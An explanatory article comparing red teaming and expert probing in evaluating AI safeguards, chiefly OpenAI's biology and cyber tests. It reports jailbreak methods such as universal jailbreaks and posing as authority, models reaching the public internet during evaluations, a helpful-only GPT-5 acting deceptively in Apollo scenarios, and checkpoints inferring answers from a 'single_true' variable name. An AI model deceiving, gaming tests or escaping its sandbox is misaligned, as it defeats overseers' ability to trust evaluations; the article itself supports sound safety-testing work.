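# Red teaming and subject-matter expert probing in the evaluation of AI safeguards

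## Capabilities, safeguards and the two kinds of expert test

Red teaming and subject-matter expert probing are two ways for people to test an AI model before its release. In subject-matter expert (SME) probing, specialists test the model on tasks from their own field and give structured ratings of what it can do and whom it could help. In red teaming, as OpenAI narrowly defined it in 2025, testers attack the protections around a model and try to obtain the output those protections should block. The best-documented cases of both concern biology, but testers now also use them in cybersecurity.

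Developers need both kinds of test because a model that contains dangerous knowledge may still be safe to offer if nobody who would misuse that knowledge can extract it. A model with weak safeguards also does little harm if it contains no information that a good library lacks. Developers therefore cannot decide whether to release a model from a virology panel's alarming verdict alone, or tell from a successful attack on a filter whether the filter was protecting anything dangerous.

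Capability here means what a model can do without safeguards. Safeguards are measures that restrict the use of its dangerous abilities, such as refusal training, filters, monitors and account bans. Residual risk is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

### Measuring a model without its protections

Refusals make capability hard to measure, because a model that declines a question about a pathogen scores zero whether or not it could have answered correctly. OpenAI addresses this with helpful-only models, which its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as models that answer any request, including harmful ones. The company produces them through post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training.

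A helpful-only model is different from a raw one, which has had no post-training. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, warn that raw models are harder to use, less helpful and generally a poor guide to the full extent of what a system can do. Testers need a model that is as usable and helpful as the finished product but does not refuse requests.

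Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a system's strongest performance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which models need special protection, evaluators should approximate what a determined adversary could extract. They should use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since better techniques may emerge after release.

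Testers can also leave the model unchanged and switch off the protections around it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, ran OpenAI models on simulated computer networks with the cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI explained that the purpose was to measure underlying capability. Its explanation appears in a report on incidents in which OpenAI models reached the public internet during outside evaluations with reduced safeguards, so this kind of measurement carries some risk.

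### The threat model and the "High" threshold in biology

How dangerous an ability is depends on who might use it. A threat model describes who that is, the steps by which they could cause harm, and where the model could help them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a company builds one. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, can browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology to identify scenarios of biological attack, the stages an attacker would have to complete, and the weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems that the attacker might exploit.

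From these stages, OpenAI picked out the critical steps, which meet three conditions: failing at the step stops or badly slows an attacker, the step recurs across different types of attacker, and AI would play a central part in completing it. The analysis also led OpenAI to assume that an attacker would have to keep coming back to the model over weeks or months, and much of its later reasoning depends on this assumption. If this is right, a single leaked answer matters much less than a universal jailbreak, which is one attack pattern that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI made preventing universal jailbreaks its main concern.

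A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, and ties both to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The help must be counterfactual, meaning that it lets the novice do more than they could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so a model does not drop below the threshold when rival models come to offer the same help.

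If a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. If a model crosses the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard. A model would be Critical in biology if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human involvement.

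OpenAI considered two pathways to harm for ChatGPT agent. The first is the High threshold itself, which the company calls the "threshold of record". It concerns uplift to novices, where uplift means how much better a person does with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The second is uplift to experts who want to create, modify and deploy known threats. Neither threshold in the framework covers this second pathway, since High concerns novices with known threats and the expert branch of Critical concerns novel ones. As the framework is written, a model could make a trained microbiologist far more effective with a known pathogen and still stay below both thresholds. OpenAI treated the pathway as an additional concern that its experts had raised, and put mitigations in place before launch. It had already named both novices and experts in a June 2025 post, where it added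 that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

OpenAI classified the agent as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small gains could together push a model over it. OpenAI has continued this practice, and in August 2026 it treated new releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. The wording of the thresholds may change, because Constantin (2026) reported that same month, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

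### The layers around ChatGPT agent

All the safeguards on the agent's biological knowledge use one classification of content. The top category is weaponization, which covers help that has hardly any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers any assistance that gives real uplift in designing, modifying, propagating or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, whether the person wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory work.

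The first safeguard is refusal training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics. A safe response can therefore be a refusal or a textbook-level overview.

The second layer is a topical classifier, a small, fast model that only separates biology from everything else. Whatever it marks as biology goes to the third layer, a reasoning monitor. The monitor is a larger model that determines which category of the classification scheme a response belongs to, and therefore whether the user may see it. The classifier and the monitor cover all of the agent's traffic, checking user messages, calls to external tools and the final output in each turn of a conversation.

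The fourth layer is account enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, search conversations for attempts to create a biological threat and ban the users responsible. They also watch for banned users who return under other accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI may notify the police.

OpenAI describes the four layers as defence in depth, but they are not fully independent. An attacker does have to get past both the model's refusals and the automated filters. However, the monitor checks only what the classifier passes on, so if the classifier fails to recognise a conversation as biology, only the refusal training can stop it in real time. Account enforcement mostly works after the fact, and its value depends on the assumption that an attacker needs weeks or months of probing. A ban the following week would achieve little against someone who could get everything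 they needed in one evening.

OpenAI also intended to offer vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the agent, which would answer dual-use questions in detail but still block weaponization. These customers would have much the same model as everyone else, with the same knowledge but different safeguards.

### The distinction of November 2025

On 19 November 2025 OpenAI published a post about its work with outside testers. The post divides third-party assessment into three forms: independent evaluations by other laboratories, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and SME probing. It lists red teaming separately, near the end, among other ways the company works with outside experts.

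In SME probing, as OpenAI describes it, experts use the model directly and report through surveys, and the company uses their reports in assessing what the model can do. OpenAI writes that this "is different from red teaming, which aims to stress test specific safeguards." According to a footnote, red teaming is also meant to "provide data for evaluation development", so the attacks testers find become material for later, repeatable tests.

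The launch of ChatGPT agent supplies an example of each.

| | Expert probing | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What the test is for | Finding out what the model can do, and for whom | Finding out whether particular safeguards hold under attack |
| Version of the agent | Helpful-only | Pre-release product with refusal training and early system-level protections |
| What the testers hand over | Survey scores and comments | Conversations they judge unsafe, each submission with a completed rubric |
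| Where the result goes | The assessment of capability | Repairs to the safeguards, and data for new evaluations |

The same experts can carry out both kinds of test, so a reader has to tell the tests apart by the version of the model and what the testers were trying to do. The sixteen members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network who attacked the agent's safeguards all had PhDs relevant to biosafety, and any of them might have tested its capabilities instead.

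OpenAI's post distinguishes tests of capabilities from tests of safeguards, but its wording is not always as clear. Before drawing the distinction, the post says that SME probing informs the company's assessment of the model's capabilities "and associated safeguards". That is reasonable if it means that expert ratings show where safeguards are most needed. It cannot mean that the probing shows whether the safeguards work, at least where the experts used a helpful-only model, because such a model lacks the refusals they would have to test. The post also says that the experts "stress-tested" a claim, but that claim was about novice uplift, which concerns the model's capabilities.

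### The older, wider meaning of red teaming

Until then OpenAI had used "red teaming" for the activities in both columns of the table. In February 2024 it answered a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) defines red teaming as a structured search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The company wanted red teamers to see a model before it had any safety mitigations, so that developers could learn its base capabilities. Further rounds would follow once the mitigations were in place, to look for gaps and test how robust they were. OpenAI later treated these two stages of red teaming as separate activities.

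US policy defined red teaming at least as broadly, in terms that cover expert probing. The 2023 executive order on AI, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, described it as organised testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, including limitations, undesirable behaviour and potential risks of misuse.

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in November 2024, give external red teaming four goals. One is to stress test mitigations, as when visual synonyms got past the defences against sexually explicit images in OpenAI's DALL-E image generators. Another is to discover new risks. Testers found, for example, that GPT-4o, a model that can converse in speech, sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted. A third is to provide independent assessment. The fourth is to bring specialist knowledge into risk assessment. In the paper's example, scientists helped evaluate how well the o1 models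 could develop protocols for biological experiments, work that OpenAI would have called SME probing a year later. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), defined red teaming even more loosely, as any structured use of people or AI to explore a new system's potential risks.

The old and new usages share one purpose: OpenAI's NIST response already described red-team findings as "seeds" for more thorough evaluations, which is the second purpose in the 2025 footnote.

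The agent's system card dates from four months before the distinction, when OpenAI's terms were still changing. In it, OpenAI uses "expert probing" and "expert deep dives" for tests of capability, but also uses "red teaming" for work by virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, who explored what a helpful-only version of the agent knew and how willing it was to assist. Because that version was trained to answer everything, its willingness reveals little about safeguards, and the exercise was valuable for what it showed about ability. The card's "red teaming for novice uplift" is harder to classify. People without a background in biology answered test questions with and without the pre-release product, so the study measured uplift, as a capability test would, but with the safeguards switched on. Its result is more direct evidence about residual risk than about either capability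 or safeguards alone.

### Usage in 2026

OpenAI has not settled the matter since. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), distinguishes claims about capability, claims about safeguards and comparisons between models. The glossary defines elicitation, safeguards and universal jailbreaks, but not red teaming or SME probing. In the text, OpenAI uses "red teaming" in the narrow sense, crediting UK AISI's "expert red teaming" with finding a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

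OpenAI's governance documents still use "red teaming" in the wide sense. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lists "human expert red-teaming" among the deeper investigations that can confirm whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, uses the phrase in the same way. It also repeats the novice threshold in biology almost word for word. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, it used a different phrase, "expert assessments", alongside its test results. Such a phrase could refer to probing in the 2025 sense or red teaming in the 2024 sense, and only a description of the set-up would show which.

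## Choosing which test a claim needs

Because the labels are unreliable, it is better to start from the claim a developer or evaluator wants to make and ask which set-up could support it. OpenAI does this in its May 2026 guidance for each of its three kinds of claim: that a model can do something, that a safeguard holds, and that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. Each kind needs a different harness, OpenAI's term for everything around a model while it works, including its prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying.

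### What each kind of claim requires

To test a capability claim, evaluators need strong elicitation within the budget a capable user would reasonably have. When UK AISI raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as performance at a given budget, not as the model's ceiling. It also suggests reporting the cost of each success, since a low success rate may be good enough for an attacker who can afford many attempts.

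To test a safeguard claim, evaluators put their effort into the attack. They define an adversary, give testers the resources that adversary would have, and look for the strongest attack on a stated configuration of safeguards. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI built a harness that kept applying its jailbreak throughout long tasks. Simpler prompting would have supported only a claim about resistance to simpler prompting. OpenAI warns of the opposite error, in which testers with far more budget than the real adversary overstate the danger.

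To test a comparative claim, evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI made several such claims when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better than Sol. It is much weaker evidence that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI attributes the gain to new training for the model itself, and the percentage does not show how much harm the remaining 8.5% could do. OpenAI also found that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests drawn from production traffic and human red teaming, but this comparison does not set a pass mark for either model.

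A safeguard claim can also be narrower than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a jailbreak evaluation of the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the evaluation measured only one layer of the defence.

### The two tests compared

Expert probing supports claims about a model's capabilities, and red teaming supports claims about its safeguards. Evaluators can use either test to compare two models by running it on both under the same conditions.

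| | SME probing | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How much could the model help with dangerous work in this field, and whom? | Can someone who attacks these safeguards get what they should block? |
| Model version | Helpful-only, with external filters off | The version meant for release, with every safeguard under test switched on |
| Participants | Specialists who have done this kind of work themselves | People skilled at attacking models, with specialists to judge the output |
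| Instructions | Try realistic tasks from your field and rate the help you receive | Obtain prohibited content by any method within the budget |
| Measure | Structured ratings of usefulness, for experts and for novices | Successful attacks, the effort each took and the severity of the content |
| What counts as failure | The model gives material help with a dangerous task | Prohibited content gets past the safeguards under test |
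| What a null result permits | "These experts, with this elicitation, found no material help" | "These attackers, within this budget, found no way through" |

A null result from either red teaming or expert probing is only modest evidence, because other people with more time or a better method may succeed. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore treat both kinds of result as lower bounds. For instance, red teamers cannot try jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

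### Why neither test replaces the other

Suppose a red team spends a week on a chatbot and obtains nothing useful for making a pathogen. The safeguards may have stopped the team, or the model may lack the information to help. Wrong or vague answers would suggest the latter. Refusals fit either explanation, since a model can refuse a question it could not have answered.

A high rating from experts describes the capabilities of an unprotected model, but ordinary users do not get that model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm follows also depends on where the model is deployed, what the user intends and which filters screen the output.

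The security firm Irregular gave a similar warning about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran without the cyber mitigations used in deployment. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and found and exploited serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems. Irregular cautioned readers against treating the results as a direct assessment of how people could misuse the protected model.

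Developers can therefore use the two tests in sequence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind uses capability evaluations to show whether mitigations are necessary and red teaming to show whether they are sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds the same order into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. The argument starts with a model that, according to capability evaluations, would give real help without safeguards. Tests of the safeguards must then show that the protected model is no more dangerous than an unprotected but less capable one.

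Bowen and colleagues consider the objection that a single test can be enough. If the unprotected model has no dangerous abilities, nobody needs to attack its safeguards, and if the safeguards reliably hold, its abilities do not matter. They reply that developers should also plan ahead, because refusals that fail today on a harmless model are a warning about the next one. The objection is still partly right, since for a single release a convincing demonstration that the model lacks dangerous abilities could settle the matter. The claim about safeguards is weaker, because a thief who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a customer who fine-tunes the model can remove or bypass them. The model's abilities then determine how bad the outcome could be.

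Testers can also end up with a version of the model that is poorly suited to answering either question. In April 2026 SecureBio tested pre-release checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-5.5 with the external biology filters off but the model's refusal training still in place. The model refused so much of one protein-design evaluation that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions from the remaining answers. Because the filters were off, SecureBio also could not tell how accurately the deployed system would refuse, and it did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks. Refusals were also hard to count, because the model sometimes declined a task and then supplied much of the answer while suggesting a safer alternative.

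Evaluators can correct for refusals by scoring only the questions that a model answers. SecureBio did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens and scored very well on the rest. But such a score is hard to interpret, since the few questions a model answers may not be typical of the test.

### The four combinations

If each result is simplified to high or low, there are four possible combinations, and one test alone cannot tell them all apart.

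If a model has low capability and strong safeguards, neither red teaming nor expert probing finds a serious problem. With low capability and weak safeguards, red teamers can easily obtain prohibited answers, but the answers are of little use to an attacker. A report that counted only successful jailbreaks would make this model look as dangerous as one with high capability and weak safeguards, where jailbreaks give attackers real help. With high capability and strong safeguards, experts find the unprotected model dangerous, while red teamers obtain little from the protected one. Such a model could still be dangerous if its safeguards failed. Bowen and colleagues would consider publishing the weights only in the first case, where the model is harmless even without working safeguards. They would not allow a capable model with weak safeguards to be deployed in any form until the safeguards improved.

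They tried the scheme on four models that newer ones have long since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These touch on hazardous knowledge but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To measure safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three with 10–15%.

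The classification depended on the capability threshold. If a score above 60% counts as dangerous, GPT-4o has high capability and weak safeguards, o1 has high capability and strong safeguards, and the other two models have low capability and strong safeguards. Raising the threshold to 80% puts GPT-4o among the low-capability models, although its behaviour is the same. Developers therefore need to set the threshold before they see the results.

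Bowen and colleagues also put the 39 requests to the models without trying to defeat their defences, so "strong" here describes only how a model responded to direct requests.

### SecureBio's paired tests of GPT-5

SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5's reasoning model before its launch in August 2025, one with its mitigations and one helpful-only. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results for both.

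SecureBio's longer tasks were long-form design problems and agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. As expected, the protected version refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version attempted the tasks. Its scores ranged from 0.15 for programming a laboratory robot, where the human baseline was 0.22, to 0.975 for a DNA design task.

The static question-and-answer tests gave a less expected result. SecureBio ran each test ten times, and the table shows the average scores in per cent, alongside those of o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

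| Test | GPT-5, protected | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, protected | o3, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 37.7 | 42.0 | not reported |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 40.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 46.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| World Class Biology | 47.6 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 47.3 |

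On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with pathogens of special concern, the protected GPT-5 scored 10.8 points higher than the helpful-only version. Random variation between runs does not plausibly explain the gap, since the standard deviations were only 3.2 and 2.6 points. Refusals do not explain it either, because they were rare or absent on the static tests and would have lowered the protected version's score.

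The two versions came from different checkpoints, the protected one from 13 July and the helpful-only one from 26 July, so they may have differed in more than their safeguards. However, the helpful-only version was the later of the two, and o3 shows a gap of 12.3 points in the same direction on the same test. This suggests that the training that removes refusals may also reduce a model's accuracy, though SecureBio's comparison cannot separate that effect from other changes between checkpoints. The gap did not appear on every test. The two GPT-5 versions were level on molecular biology, and o3's helpful-only version scored slightly higher than the protected one on World Class Biology. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model family, to be helpful-only and found that it kept its accuracy on their chemistry questions, so removing refusals does not always reduce accuracy.

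Helpful-only training can also change behaviour other than refusal, so a helpful-only model may differ from the released model in more than its refusals. Apollo Research tested helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-5 in scenarios designed to provoke deception. The helpful-only model acted deceptively in 28% of them and the ordinary model in roughly 4%.

A helpful-only score is therefore not necessarily an upper bound on what the released model can do. Where the protected version answers the questions, evaluators can run both versions and use the higher score. But the protected version refuses the agentic tasks, so only the helpful-only score is available, and it may be too low by an unknown amount.

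OpenAI has since made the pairs easier to compare. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave SecureBio the launch candidate and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of the same checkpoint. It also gave METR (2026), a research nonprofit, both a final and a railfree version. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree model set a record on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, while the launch candidate refused the task outright. This one refusal does not show that the safeguards were strong. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tried a separate set of high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of them, whereas the best models refuse over 90%.

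### A mixed case: planning violent attacks

OpenAI's test of whether GPT-5 could help plan violent attacks combined features of expert probing and red teaming, so it fits neither column of the comparison. The company recruited 25 red teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. As in expert probing, it wanted to assess a capability, in this case how useful the model would be for planning an attack, and it encouraged the specialists to explore risks suggested by their own experience. But the model had its safety training, and the testers tried to get round it, for instance by posing as people in authority. They also identified possible jailbreaks and judged how well these worked, as red teamers would.

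The score came from a different procedure, in which testers saw answers from GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which model had written which, and rated which was safer. They rated GPT-5's answer safer in 65.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%).

This result supports the comparison claim that these specialists found GPT-5's answers safer than o3's when they were trying to plan attacks. It does not show that GPT-5 lacks the ability to help with attacks, since nobody in the campaign tested an unprotected version. Nor does it show that the safeguards are sufficient, since both models could have given dangerous answers. OpenAI attributes the difference partly to the amount of detail in the responses and also credits safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Its account of the campaign gives no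 count of successful jailbreaks, which would have been more direct evidence about the safeguards.

OpenAI calls the effect large and reports a Cohen's h (a standard measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.61, but by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figure also compares GPT-5's 65.1% with o3's 34.9%, although each determines the other because the two must sum to 100%. Measured against an even split, the effect would be about half as big. The confidence interval is as narrow as one would expect from some 4,500 independent comparisons, but ratings by the same 25 people are not independent. Another group of specialists might therefore differ by more than the interval implies.

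### Questions that sort any exercise

A reader can work out what an exercise tested, whatever its label, by asking five questions.

1. **Which protections were active?** Refusal training, external filters and account enforcement need separate answers, because testers may have switched off some and not others.
2. **What did the organisers ask participants to do?** Completing a task from one's own field tests capability. Obtaining something that the developer has tried to block tests safeguards.
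3. **What did the score count?** It may record correct or useful answers, successful attacks, or a preference for one model over another.
4. **What was the standard?** A capability score needs a human baseline or a threshold, and a safeguard score needs a definition of prohibited content and of the attacker's budget. A score measured only against another model supports only a comparison.
5. **What else could have produced a zero?** If ignorance and refusal are both possible, a zero is not good evidence of either inability or protection.

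By these questions, SecureBio's "red teaming" of the helpful-only ChatGPT agent tested capability, while the agent's novice quiz study measured residual risk.

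## How to run a subject-matter expert probe

Most of what can go wrong in an expert probe happens before the specialists start, when the organisers choose the question, the panel and the model version.

Governments were running something similar by 2024. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 that December, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested it with its UK counterpart (UK AISI). *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists three methods: question answering, agent tasks and "qualitative probing". In the probing, a scientific expert reviewed the model as it worked to understand its abilities and limits in more detail. Specialists at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also helped US AISI with its cyber tests, and specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.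 The institutes' public overview gives scores from the other two methods but no separate findings from the probing, so readers cannot tell whether the experts noticed anything the scores did not show.

### State the capability question

Experts need a question that specifies a user, a task and a baseline, such as "Would this model get a biology graduate through this stage of the work more reliably than a search engine?" If two experts disagree on the answer, they can at least find out why. That is harder with "Is this model dangerous in biology?", which specifies none of the three.

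A probe's question should come from the threshold the developer has to apply. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and the expert branch of Critical, for example, need separate probes because they concern different users and threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also distinguishes between attackers, from lone individuals to state programmes, because different people would get stuck at different points. To prepare for models that might reach Critical in biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. The workshop helped the company define five bottlenecks: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Each could have its own probe.

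If the question is too vague, the experts' reports will contain general praise that nobody can compare with a threshold. Combining two questions in one exercise can also make one of them harder to answer. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, the experts wanted to learn how readily the model answered high-risk questions and how far its dual-use knowledge extended, but each refusal reduced what they could learn about that knowledge.

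### Recruit across the relevant skills

A biological project needs several kinds of expertise, and a panel should include people who have done each kind of work themselves. The three SecureBio experts who probed GPT-5.5 all had PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience. Their fields included neurovirology, immunity, microbial genomics and bacterial evolution. They spent about 22 hours in total with the model.

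For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio used staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some users, including laboratory experts with limited computational experience. The mix of expertise suited the model because programmers alone might have thought that help trivial, and virologists alone might not have been able to check the code.

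Practical experience is more useful than seniority, since a model's mistakes often concern details that only someone who has run the experiment would notice. If the panel must estimate how much the model would help novices, it should also include someone who trains students and knows where they go wrong. Panel members do not need to be good at jailbreaking, unlike biology specialists who act as attackers in a red team.

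Gaps in a panel's expertise become apparent when several members skip the same tasks or judge an answer by how plausible it sounds. Adding specialists can fill these gaps, but ratings from a panel of fewer than ten people will still be weak statistical evidence.

### Choose the model version and the tools

The panel should normally use a helpful-only model with external filters off. Because GPT-5.5 still had its refusal training, two of SecureBio's three experts had difficulty assessing its knowledge of their own areas of virology, so the panel learned least about the most important subjects. On other topics, where the model refused less, its answers were consistently strong and accurate.

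SecureBio generally asks developers for two model snapshots, one close to the deployed configuration and one without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. It discloses which configurations it had for each evaluation and says in its public report if the access was insufficient.

A helpful-only version may be worse at the work, as some of the GPT-5 results suggested, but it is hard to predict which version will do better. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, OpenAI found that Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and Astra scored 0.42. A panel can check for such differences by running the same few harmless tasks on both versions.

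If the model still refuses some requests, experts should record the refusals separately from wrong answers, because how evaluators count them can decide the result. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals were counted as failures and 90% when they were counted as successes. OpenAI's indicative threshold was 80%.

The model should also have the tools that a serious user would give it. US AISI found that o1 did better on biology research questions, particularly those about DNA and protein sequences, when it had bioinformatics software. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now asks everyone who evaluates the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex.

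Faulty tools leave traces in the transcripts, such as failed calls, truncated answers or tasks that the model abandons halfway. The version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better optimised for tool use might still do better on many of the tests.

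### Let the experts write whole scenarios

Most benchmark questions test one step at a time. An expert who works through a project scenario with the model, from the first idea to a finished plan, also sees whether the steps fit together and whether the model still follows a constraint set an hour earlier. Experts should write these scenarios themselves because they know which details decide whether real work succeeds.

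When experts choose their own scenarios, their ratings are hard to compare because each expert has tested the model on different tasks. A sensible compromise is to give everyone a few common tasks and leave the rest of the time for their own scenarios. Some of the common tasks should be easy enough for any recent model to complete, so that a failure suggests a fault in the set-up.

Unpublished research makes good test material because the model is unlikely to have memorised it and cannot look it up. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio's experts gave the model a set of samples and a research aim from an unpublished study. The model proposed largely the same experiments as the study and correctly interpreted two of its figures. This is stronger evidence of scientific reasoning than a good summary of a published paper.

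A model can look worse than it is if a missing file makes the scenario impossible, or better if an unintended clue makes it easy. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out binders from five candidates without being told that there was exactly one. Some interim checkpoints inferred the number from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". Organisers should therefore read transcripts of successes as well as failures.

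The scenarios may themselves be hazardous, so organisers also need rules for storing and publishing them. OpenAI shares its representative biological attack scenarios only with selected outside reviewers.

### Fix the comparators

Uplift is the difference between what people can do with the model and what they can do without it, so experts who have nothing to compare the model with can only rate how good its answers are. A search engine is the most relevant comparison for OpenAI's High threshold, because that threshold's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Comparing the model with an earlier one shows what the new release adds. Comparing it with a human colleague shows how close it comes to a knowledgeable person the user could ask for advice.

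The earlier model is the most convenient of these baselines, but using it can hide a large total gain. If each release is only slightly more helpful than the last, a panel that compares only consecutive models will never report a large gain. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High partly because it worried about small gains accumulating.

The comparison is also difficult if the two models refuse different requests, as SecureBio found when it compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. US AISI and UK AISI compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, intending to show only relative improvement.

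Experts should try at least part of each task with the comparator instead of relying on their memory of it. What they learn with the first tool helps them with the second, so half of the panel should start with the model and half with the search engine. A missing or badly chosen comparator often shows in the comments, for instance when experts rate the model's uplift highly but add that they could have found the same information online in ten minutes.

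### Collect ratings and reasons

Experts should fill in the survey after each task, while they still remember where the model went wrong, and give a reason for every rating. The survey also needs separate questions about different kinds of user, because the same model answer can help a trained virologist a great deal and a beginner hardly at all.

OpenAI used this approach with the panel it described in November 2025. It invited subject-matter experts to try their own end-to-end biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The experts rated how much the model could help someone like themselves compared with a novice, based on how useful its guidance was in their scenarios. They also noted which steps the model materially helped with and where it gave only less helpful summaries. OpenAI wanted to know whether the system could bring a motivated novice "materially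 closer to competent execution". OpenAI says the system cards for both launches included the exercise, but its post doesn't give the scores or the size of the panel.

The expert and novice ratings are relevant to different parts of a threat model. A high rating for experts and a low one for novices suggests that the model saves time for people who could already do most of the work. A high rating for novices is directly relevant to the High threshold.

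The rating for novices is also the less reliable of the two, because experts have to imagine not knowing what they know. They may fill gaps in the model's instructions or correct its mistakes without noticing. During SecureBio's GPT-5.5 assessment, the model misread a publication and maintained its false conclusion under further questioning until the expert pointed out the error. A novice would probably have believed the false conclusion. Experts should therefore note each time they fill a gap or correct a mistake, because a novice might have failed there.

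Anthropic has a comparable exercise that it calls "expert red teaming". Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists the exercise among the biological risk results, next to the uplift trials. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, at least twelve experts took part and gave a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. They considered the model a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but does not consistently produce novel insights. This description is more informative than the rating, because another survey might define a 2 differently.

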